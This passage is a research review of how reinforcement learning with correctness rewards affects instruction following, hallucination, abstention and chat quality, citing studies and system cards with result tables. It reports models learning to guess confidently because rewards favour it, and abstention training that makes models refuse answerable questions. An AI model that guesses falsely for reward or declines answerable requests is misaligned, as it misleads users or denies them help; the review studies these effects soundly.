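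A user who asks once is better off after this training, but a developer who wants to train the model further with GRPO gets no training signal from prompts on which every attempt fails. On IFEval, a drop of 9.8 points means that about 53 prompts no longer produce any successes to reinforce. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, might bring back a few successes on some of these prompts, since RL usually makes a model's answers less varied.

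Training on mathematics changes the model's token distributions mostly at the start of the answer. Wei and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL divergence and runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. On IFEval prompts, the divergence between Qwen3-8B-Base and its mathematics-trained version averaged 0.139 at the first token, 0.032 over the next three, and 0.0015 far into the answer. Even where the two models differed most, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three 98.6% of the time. This fits the idea that RL reweights approaches the model already has.

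The study doesn't show that these openings cause the failures on IFEval. Wei and colleagues forced the starting models and the models trained on written constraints to begin their answers in particular ways, but they didn't do this with the mathematics-trained models, and they measured the effect only on mathematics. They also ran each kind of training only once.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) recommends that developers either reward instruction following explicitly or test it separately after this kind of training. If Wei and colleagues are right, such a test could show an improvement without revealing the loss if it uses only one answer per prompt.

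### Correct and compliant in the same answer

Separate scores for correctness and compliance don't measure how often an answer is both correct and compliant. Wei and colleagues counted this for versions of Qwen3-8B-Base that they had trained for longer, sampling 16 answers to each of 290 prompts from MathIF and 290 from ReasonIF. The last column is the product of the two separate rates, which is the joint rate we would expect if correctness and compliance were unrelated.

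| Benchmark | Training | Correct | Compliant | Both | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathIF | None | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| MathIF | RL on mathematics | 47.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| MathIF | RL on constraints | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 | 16.2 |
| ReasonIF | None | 46.7 | 23.9 | 10.9 | 11.2 |
| ReasonIF | RL on mathematics | 52.2 | 23.5 | 12.6 | 12.3 |
| ReasonIF | RL on constraints | 43.8 | 39.1 | 17.1 | 17.1 |

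RL on mathematics left compliance roughly unchanged on both benchmarks. The evaluation would probably have detected a loss as large as the 5.5 points that Fu and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-7B. The two studies used different starting models, training problems and subsets of MathIF, so either result could be typical. The ReasonIF results also weaken the suggestion that correctness rewards made models ignore instructions about their reasoning, because this model ignored most of those instructions before RL and about as many afterwards.

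Wei and colleagues stress that an 11-point gain in correctness on MathIF produced only 2.4 points more answers that were both correct and compliant. A compliance rate of 25% would produce roughly the same result, since only about a quarter of the newly correct answers would happen to comply. The last two columns are close in every row, so a correct answer is about as likely to comply as an incorrect one. These averages could still hide a mild trade-off between correctness and compliance within each prompt. Hard problems tend to lower both rates, so correct answers and compliant answers are concentrated on the same easy prompts.

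### Is the trade-off fixed?

If reasoning and instruction following compete, training a model to follow instructions should make it worse at mathematics. Two studies from 2026 tested this and got very different results.

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train six models to follow instructions in their reasoning, in order to keep private information out of it. The best method uses one small set of add-on weights for the reasoning and another for the answer. With it, Qwen3-14B satisfied 53.1% of MathIF's constraints in its reasoning, up from 36.2%, and 82.6% in its answers, up from 73.0%. But it solved only 28.0% of the problems, down from 45.0%. Correctness fell by between 14 and 19 percentage points across all six models.

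Puerto and colleagues call the trade-off inherent but also say that their small training sets, of 1,000 to 3,000 examples, may have caused overfitting. Kwon and colleagues had found a similar trade-off. With 238 training examples, GPT-OSS-20B's compliance on ReasonIF rose from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After 715 more examples, compliance was 44% and accuracy was 68%.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that avoids most of this loss. The method finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks the instruction, replaces a token or two, and lets the model continue from there. It then trains the model only on the replaced tokens, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour elsewhere. Qwen3-32B's compliance on ReasonIF rose from 13% to 97%, while its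 accuracy on the same questions fell from 96% to 95%. Its accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a much harder mathematics test, fell from 61% to 59%, a drop about the size of the variation between training runs. One of the SFT methods tested for comparison reached 92% compliance, but accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench fell to 43%.

How much mathematical accuracy a model loses by learning to follow instructions therefore depends heavily on how it is trained, though two limitations leave the question open. The trained model followed only 34% of instructions of types it hadn't seen in training, so much of its 97% score reflects skill at six particular constraints. Yakovleva and colleagues also removed the reasoning instruction before measuring accuracy. The model clearly kept its mathematical ability, but it might solve fewer problems when it has to follow such an instruction, for example by reasoning in capital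 letters.

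## Factual errors and abstention after RL with correctness rewards

Training a model on mathematics can change how many false statements it makes, even though the training doesn't teach it facts such as birthdays or drug doses. It can change how well the model uses what it already knows and how often it guesses. The evidence is fairly consistent on guessing but not on factual recall.

### When a guess pays

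A correctness reward gives 0 for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know", so a guess never earns less than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that benchmarks create the same incentive to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine, including IFEval, give no credit for abstaining. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

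A penalty for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p>c/(1+c)$. To make abstention better below a chosen confidence $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

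Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the prompt. Without it, a cautious model will score higher when the penalty for wrong answers is high and a bold one when it is low, and neither is better in general. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can do well at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers.

The effect on training is easy to see with GRPO. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". These are the advantages under a plain correctness reward and with a penalty of 1:

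| Reply | Correctness reward | With a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | −0.38 | +0.71 |

The correctness reward makes "I don't know" less likely, exactly as it does a wrong answer. With the penalty, training reinforces abstention instead.

If all eight attempts had failed or abstained, every advantage would have been zero. Training therefore makes abstention less likely on problems that the model can sometimes solve, where abstaining is often the wrong response anyway. This is harmful if the tendency to always answer carries over to questions the model can't answer.

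### Unanswerable mathematics problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 DeepScaleR problems using PPO with a correctness reward, then tested them on three sets of unanswerable questions: UMWP, a set of math word problems written by people; SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as where all aliens are located; and a test set from their own collection, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM).

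OpenAI's o3-mini generated the problems in SUM by altering DeepScaleR problems to make them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The solver is given the average of the remaining numbers and has to find the erased one. Without the words "starting with 1", many answers are possible. A model trained in the ordinary way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

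All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after ordinary RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 30% to 8% on UMWP. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only a refusal earned the reward. Each cell below gives the refusal rate after ordinary RL, followed by the rate after RL with the unanswerable problems:

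| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the change did not lower the score on MATH500, but it lowered scores by 5 points on GSM8K, 7 points on a set of 40 competition problems, and smaller amounts on two other tests. The change had little effect on the 1.5B model until the mixture contained 30% unanswerable problems, which raised the model's average refusal rate to about 90%.

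Before RL, the models' average refusal rates across the three sets were already low, between 0 and about 20%, so RL removed a weak tendency to refuse. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, and only that exact phrase in the answer box counted as a refusal. A model that explained in its own words what was missing would have scored zero. The instruction makes the low rates after ordinary RL more striking, but the high rates after the modified training may depend on it, and few users include such an instruction in their questions.

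The 99% score on SelfAware also calls for some caution, because the test used only the dataset's unanswerable questions. A model that refused every factual question would score 100%. The mathematics scores show that the models still solve problems, but Shi and colleagues report no similar check for answerable factual questions.

The reward can also encourage too many refusals. Suppose 10% of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which. Refusing earns an average reward of 0.1, while answering earns 0.9 times the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing is therefore better whenever that chance is below about 11%, as it is for many hard but answerable problems. If half the problems are unanswerable, refusing is at least as good as answering, however able the model is. The results fit this: with half the training problems unanswerable, average accuracy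 on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two authors reviewed 300 of the problems o3-mini had modified and judged 87% properly unanswerable, with only moderate agreement.

### Abstention across training stages

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, with over 35,000 unanswerable ones from 20 datasets. One is how much of a drug to give a dog, given the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A judge model decides whether each response abstains, so the tested models don't have to use a fixed phrase. The judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

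They tested the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each training stage. At both 8B and 70B, abstention mostly improved during SFT and DPO, then fell after RL with correctness rewards. This is good evidence about the effect of RL because each copy is the starting point for the next. However, Tülu's RL stage also rewarded following written constraints, so the mathematics rewards may not be the only cause. SFT had also already caused a sharp drop in abstention on questions with missing context, like the one about the dog.

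The best-known figure from AbstentionBench, an average drop of 24% in abstention after "reasoning fine-tuning", comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, which learned by SFT to imitate another model's reasoning. Neither model received a correctness reward, so the figure is not a result about RL. Both may still have learned behavior that such a reward produced in their teacher models.

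As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another.

The models often detect that a question is missing information. Their chains of thought contained more expressions of uncertainty than their final answers did. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports that reasoning models identify missing information early, yet their chains of thought are at least as long as those for answerable questions.

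If the models can already detect a missing premise, a little training might be enough to make them act on it. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, gave Qwen3 models ten updates on a single unanswerable arithmetic problem. Each model learned to match a frozen copy of itself whose prompt told it to abstain when appropriate. Abstention improved on seven benchmarks, including history and graduate-level science, and reasoning on unanswerable questions shortened by about half. For the 4B and 8B models, this worked better than training on more than a thousand examples. Ten updates are unlikely to teach a new skill, so the result supports the idea that these models had kept the ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

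### The dispute over closed-book facts

Most factual questions, unlike questions with a missing premise, have a right answer, which the model may or may not have learned. For these questions, the studies' results conflict even on the direction of the change after RL with correctness rewards.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared released reasoning models with earlier or non-reasoning versions. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and TriviaQA, an easier set of about 18,000. These are the percentages of right answers:

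| Comparison | Reasoning training | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | SFT, then RL | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | SFT, then RL | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-9B → GLM-4-Z1-9B | SFT, then RL | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-32B-Base → GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT, then RL | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-Base → MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
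| Qwen2.5-7B → DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |

All four models trained with SFT and then RL improved on both tests, while the RL-only models mostly got worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT before RL protects against factual errors. SFT alone didn't, as all five models trained only to imitate reasoning had lower average scores than their base models.

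The pattern is suggestive, but the two groups differ in more than the SFT stage. The RL-only models are research models trained with RL directly from a base model. DeepSeek-R1 is a finished product, and its other training stages could also have helped with factual questions.

The baselines differ too. The three RL-only models and GLM-4-Z1-32B are compared with the base models they started from, but the other three models are not. R1 is compared with DeepSeek-V3, which had already gone through its own post-training and was not R1's starting point. The Qwen3 comparison uses one finished model with thinking switched on and off, so it measures the value of reasoning before answering rather than the effect of RL on what a model can recall.

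The RL-only models might also lose points partly because they fail to give an answer. Yao and colleagues found that these models were more likely to get stuck repeating the same flawed reasoning, or to give a final answer that didn't match their chain of thought. MiMo's 30-point loss on TriviaQA seems too large to come from forgotten facts alone. Users would still get a bad answer, but fixing the repetition and mismatched answers would not require teaching the model the facts again.

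Li and Ng (2025) are more pessimistic in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, concluding that reasoning training greatly increases factual errors even after SFT. They compared six pairs of models on three benchmarks. But in four of the pairs, the reasoning model was distilled through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Only DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were trained with large-scale RL.

The DeepSeek pair appears in both studies, so it separates the choice of models from the choice of tests:

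| Benchmark | What the score measures | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Right answers to hard questions | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | Right answers to easier questions | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers where misconceptions are common | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers to Chinese questions | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | Picking the correct one of two answers | 70.6 | 51.8 |

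Yao and colleagues found improvement in the same two models in which Li and Ng found a decline, so much of the disagreement must come from the benchmarks and how the groups ran them.

More guessing could explain part of the difference. Suppose a model answers 240 of 1,000 questions correctly and declines 200. If training makes it attempt those 200 and it gets 30 right, its accuracy rises by 3 points, but it also makes 170 more false statements. SimpleQA accuracy would reflect only the 3-point gain. TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it makes no false claim, so declining counts as truthful and wrong guesses would lower the score. Knowing how often the two DeepSeek models declined would test this explanation, but neither paper reports it.

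On HaluEval-QA, the model has to choose between two answers, so guessing instead of abstaining can't explain the fall in scores. R1's 51.8% is about what random choices would give. Some distilled models scored far lower, down to 11.6%, which suggests that many of their answers were unreadable or unfinished, a problem that also affects other HaluEval results.

Li and Ng's results also include an exception, OpenAI's o1, which scored 3 to 8 points higher than GPT-4o on all three of their benchmarks. The two models differ in many unknown ways, so this is weak evidence that RL helps, but it does count against a general rule that reasoning models make more factual errors. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and treats the effect of SFT followed by RL as unsettled.

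### Do rewards for final answers cause false reasoning?

Li and Ng attribute R1's factual errors to rewards that ignore the steps between question and answer. They examined 200 HaluEval-QA questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. This shows where R1 goes wrong on questions chosen because it failed them. A matching sample of questions that only V3 got wrong would help show whether false steps are a particular problem for R1.

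They also give a three-part theoretical explanation. If right answers are rare, the training signal is usually zero and occasionally large, which makes learning unstable. The model has to keep trying varied answers to find the rare successes, and some of those answers will be false. Finally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer gets no signal, so it can stay wrong indefinitely.

These arguments better explain why RL may fail to correct errors than why it would create new ones. If a model gets no signal on a question, its answers to that question stay roughly the same. The argument about variety also fits poorly with the evidence that RL usually makes a model's answers less varied. The strongest part of the explanation may be that a false sentence in a successful solution gets the same positive advantage as a true one, so training reinforces both.

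### PersonQA and later system cards

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, now history, started much of the public debate about reasoning models and factual errors. In their system card, OpenAI (2025) gave results on PersonQA, an internal test of public facts about people. The card gives the rates of right answers and hallucinations. If both are shares of all questions, the remainder is the share that the model left unanswered:

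| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, but o3 also gave more right answers. Headlines concentrated on the hallucinations. OpenAI explained that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, and said that more research was needed to find the cause. On the calculation above, o3 attempted 29 more questions in every 100 than o1, giving 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. A user is better off with o3 if a wrong answer does less than about 70% as much harm as a right answer does good. For most questions about real people, a wrong answer surely does more harm than that.

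A reward for guessing would produce this result, but OpenAI trained both o1 and o3 with RL and didn't isolate the cause. Outsiders can't easily investigate it either. Willison (2025) noted a few days after the release that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA.

Later figures come from different tests and can't be compared with these. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reports false claims at these rates on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations:

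| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The rates are low partly because ordinary conversations contain many easy claims. They rose before they fell, so not every new model improved on the one before it.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests of factual hallucinations and input hallucinations. It reports that, on nearly every measure of honesty, the model did better than any earlier Claude model tested. Developers choose these tests and their conditions, which limits what outsiders can learn. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that its system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had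 run the evaluations.

### Rewards for factual reasoning

Li and Ng's remedy, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), checks each sentence of the reasoning against passages from Wikipedia. A separate model scores a sentence +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a right answer.

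FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences, so it directly penalizes false steps on the way to a right answer. In ordinary GRPO, every token in a right answer might get an advantage of +1.73. With FSPO, a sentence in that answer that the passages contradict would get −1.73 instead. In a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, a supported sentence would get +0.58.

Li and Ng trained models on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 multi-step factual questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its MATH500 score rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. The instruction-tuned version also improved on TruthfulQA, from 36.7% to 54.0%. These gains reflect both the new reward and the training on factual questions, so a comparison with plain GRPO on the same data is fairer. In that comparison, FSPO does better on both MATH500 and HaluEval-QA,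 but Li and Ng plot the results without giving the numbers.

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar check with a reward for abstaining. A right final answer earns 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model can earn up to one more point for the share of facts in its reasoning that an external source supports, and it gains or loses a point for format. If $p$ is the model's confidence that its answer is right, the expected reward for answering is $2p-(1-p)$ before the points for facts and format, so refusing is better when $p$ is below two thirds.

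They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 300 SimpleQA questions. The published percentages correspond to these counts, which include two variants of the method and TruthRL, a rival with separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 |
| KnowRL without the reward for supported facts | 6 | 182 | 112 |
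| KnowRL with −1 for refusing | 3 | 236 | 61 |
| TruthRL | 4 | 183 | 113 |

KnowRL turned 61 wrong answers into refusals and left the number of right answers unchanged. That is an improvement for users, but the model didn't learn or recall any more facts. The reward for supported facts made a difference of only nine questions out of 300 on this test, which could be chance. On a Chinese version of the test, wrong answers were less common without this reward (41.0%) than with it (58.3%).

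The improvement seems to come mostly from the reward for refusing. When Ren and colleagues set that reward to −1, the same as for a wrong answer, refusing could no longer score higher than guessing, and the improvement disappeared. Refusals rose early in this run, then fell as the model learned to guess.

KnowRL's effect on reasoning was small and mixed. On GPQA-Diamond, the DeepSeek model fell from 40.9% to 36.9% in a single run, but rose from 45.5% to 47.0% when Ren and colleagues averaged five answers per question.

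### Newer rewards for abstention

Rewards with three outcomes have become common. *TIAR* (2026) credits TruthRL with cutting hallucination rates by 19.1%. *KARL* (2026) explains that earlier factuality rewards accounted for a model's confidence or the limits of its knowledge, and that TruthRL added explicit treatment of abstention.

The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model should be before it answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount $r$ for "I don't know", so abstaining is better when the model's confidence is below $(1+r)/2$. This threshold is 25% when $r$ is −0.5 and 75% when $r$ is 0.5. In *TIAR*, the user specifies a risk level $t$ and abstaining earns $2t-1$. With the same rewards of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, the threshold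 is $t$.

Training may not reach even a well-chosen threshold. If a model starts out weak, abstaining may earn the highest expected reward on almost every problem. Once all its attempts at a problem are abstentions, every advantage is zero, so the problem provides no gradient toward answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of this collapse into abstention and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

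Its remedy is closest to methods that reward a right answer together with an accurate statement of confidence. These methods use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence gets a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.01 at 10% confidence. The model can therefore keep trying to answer while still being rewarded for expressing doubt when it is likely to be wrong.

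### Answers based on a supplied document

None of these results establishes whether RL on mathematics makes answers less grounded, because SimpleQA, PersonQA and TruthfulQA test what a model says from memory. TriviaQA normally comes with passages, but Yao and colleagues removed them to make the models answer from memory too. A model could guess more often when answering from memory and still summarise a contract faithfully. It could also improve its recall but become less grounded, by adding true facts that the document doesn't contain.

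The CoQA scores from before and after RL don't settle the question either, because they measure overlap with a short reference answer rather than whether the passage supports the model's answer. A direct test would be to run FACTS Grounding on one model before and after RL on mathematics and report the answer lengths.

AbstentionBench comes a little closer to measuring grounding, because some of its datasets, such as SQuAD 2.0, include questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. Abstaining on these is part of staying grounded. But when the model does answer, AbstentionBench doesn't check whether the text supports each claim.

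Training a model to abstain can also make it less useful with documents. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models on questions with retrieved documents, some of which they should decline. Two models called Trust-Align, fine-tuned to abstain when the documents don't state the answer, changed as follows:

| Model | Correct abstention | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
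| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |

The 3B model abstained on 56% of the answerable questions (395). Its starting model had answered 43% of these correctly, which accounts for about 24 points of the 26-point drop in accuracy. However, *DeclineCraft* also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge. A test that allowed only information from the documents would count some of those abstentions as correct.

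## Chat quality after training on mathematics

RL on mathematics usually raises the chat scores of base models, which can barely hold a conversation before training. It changes the scores of most instruction-tuned models only a little. After training, both kinds of model score well below models trained on chat requests with a preference reward.

### RL-trained and distilled models

In September 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues compared four models tuned for mathematics with ordinary instruction-tuned models and with models they had themselves trained on a preference reward. Only one of the four, SimpleRL-Zoo, was trained with RL on mathematics. The other three were distilled by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning. WildBench scores here run from −100 to 100, and the other scores from 0 to 100.

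| Model | Training | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none (base model) | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 39.1 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (Qwen 7B) | RL on mathematics | 4.9 | 35.4 | 8.5 | 53.2 |
| OpenThinker2-7B (Qwen) | distilled | 15.8 | 47.7 | 17.5 | 68.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | distilled | −29.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | distilled | −10.2 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
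| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ordinary tuning | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ordinary tuning | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLMT-Zero | RL on chat, preference reward | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 54.0 |

On WildBench, every mathematics model scored below the instruction-tuned model of its family. Results on the other three tests were more mixed. SimpleRL-Zoo came close to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval and beat it on creative writing, and OpenThinker2-7B beat it on all three.

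Bhaskar and colleagues report that their models lead the mathematics models by 10 to 25 points on average, but in their published scores the lead ranges from 5 to 46 points, depending on which two models are compared. The fairest comparison for RL is between SimpleRL-Zoo and the chat-trained model in the last row, because both went straight from the same base model to RL. The chat-trained model leads by about 10 points on average.

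### Chat scores before and after RL on mathematics

Bhaskar and colleagues also ran a more controlled test. They took two copies of Llama-3.1-8B trained to chat with SFT, one of which reasoned before answering, and gave each 120 steps of RL on mathematics. The reasoning copy improved from 18.8% to 24.7% on MATH-500, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 29.7 to 28.5 and its WildBench score from −1.6 to −1.8. The other copy lost 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and gained 3.2 on WildBench. These changes in chat scores are small enough that they could be noise, though longer training might have had a larger effect. When the reasoning copy was instead trained for 120 steps on chat prompts with a preference reward, it scored 52.3 on AlpacaEval and 38.1 on WildBench.

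RL on mathematics and RL on chat differ in both the prompts and the reward. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of steps:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
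| Mathematics | answer key | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many fields | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many fields | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Replacing the answer key with a reward model on the same mathematics problems added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Switching to chat prompts with the same reward model added another 26.9 points. The prompts therefore matter at least as much as the reward. Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in correctness, so even a reward model that scores good writing highly has little difference in writing quality to reward.

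RL on mathematics raised the base model's AlpacaEval score by 25.6 points. Much of that gain may come from learning to finish an answer. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's responses hit the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after RL. When Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already answer requests, RL raised AlpacaEval only from 20.8 to 23.3 and Arena-Hard from 26.0 to 27.2.

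Yin and colleagues took a model with more chat ability, the one in the last row of the table, and trained it further on mathematics with an answer key. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while its Arena-Hard score rose slightly, from 79.4 to 80.2. The nine-point loss is too large for the choice of prompts to explain, but length-controlled scores were unstable in this study, rising by 16 points over the last third of the chat training while the raw win rate rose by 10. Part of the loss may therefore come from the length correction, and the paper gives no raw win rate after the mathematics stage to check this.

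The post-training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also puts preference RL before RL on mathematics. The paper argues that the model should forget little, because both kinds of reward favour accurate answers without padding. It predicts forgetting mainly where rewards conflict, for example when one favours short answers and the other detailed working. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the opposite order, with a separate RLHF stage after RL with verifiable rewards to improve instruction following and overall interaction quality.

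### Reasoning first, then a preference reward

Bhaskar and colleagues wanted models to answer everyday requests with the long chain of thought that RLVR produces. Their method, RL with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT), keeps the RLVR objective but replaces the answer key with a reward model, which scores only the answer, not the chain of thought. The training prompts are about 7,500 real user requests, mostly conversational. Before RL, most of the models went through SFT on 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a written plan.

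For every model trained this way, they trained a second one with the same prompts, reward and settings but without the reasoning. These are the average scores on WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2, after SFT and then after RL:

| Starting model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 → 32.1 | 11.5 → 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 → 31.0 | 18.8 → 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 → 35.8 | 19.4 → 44.0 |
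| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 → 31.8 | 21.1 → 39.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the preference reward, which added 15 to 25 points without reasoning. With reasoning, the final scores were another 3 to 8 points higher. The reasoning copies of the two base models were already ahead after SFT, and RL narrowed their lead. RL widened the lead for the two instruction-tuned models.

Asking a model to think first isn't enough to improve its chat quality. When Bhaskar and colleagues prompted Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8. Scoring the chain of thought along with the answer also lowered the Llama-3.1-8B model's average over seven benchmarks, from 42.1 to 36.4.

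They also ran a blind human comparison on 50 WildBench prompts. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the version without reasoning on 31 of them (62%). This agrees with the judges' results, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so it is weak evidence on its own.

### AlpacaEval rises while constraint following falls

The same models got worse at following written constraints. Here are the two instruction-tuned models at each stage, with reasoning:

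| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Start | 37.1 | 28.2 | 71.5 |
| | After SFT | 33.7 | 21.8 | 66.4 |
| | After RL | 50.5 | 20.1 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Start | 32.1 | 23.8 | 75.6 |
| | After SFT | 34.5 | 24.8 | 72.3 |
| | After RL | 58.7 | 22.1 | 57.1 |

Over the full training, Qwen gained 13.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 8.1 on IFBench. The two changes mostly happened at different stages. SFT caused 6.4 points of the IFBench loss, and RL produced the whole AlpacaEval gain. Qwen passed only about five fewer of the 294 IFBench prompts after RL than before it, a difference that could be due to chance.

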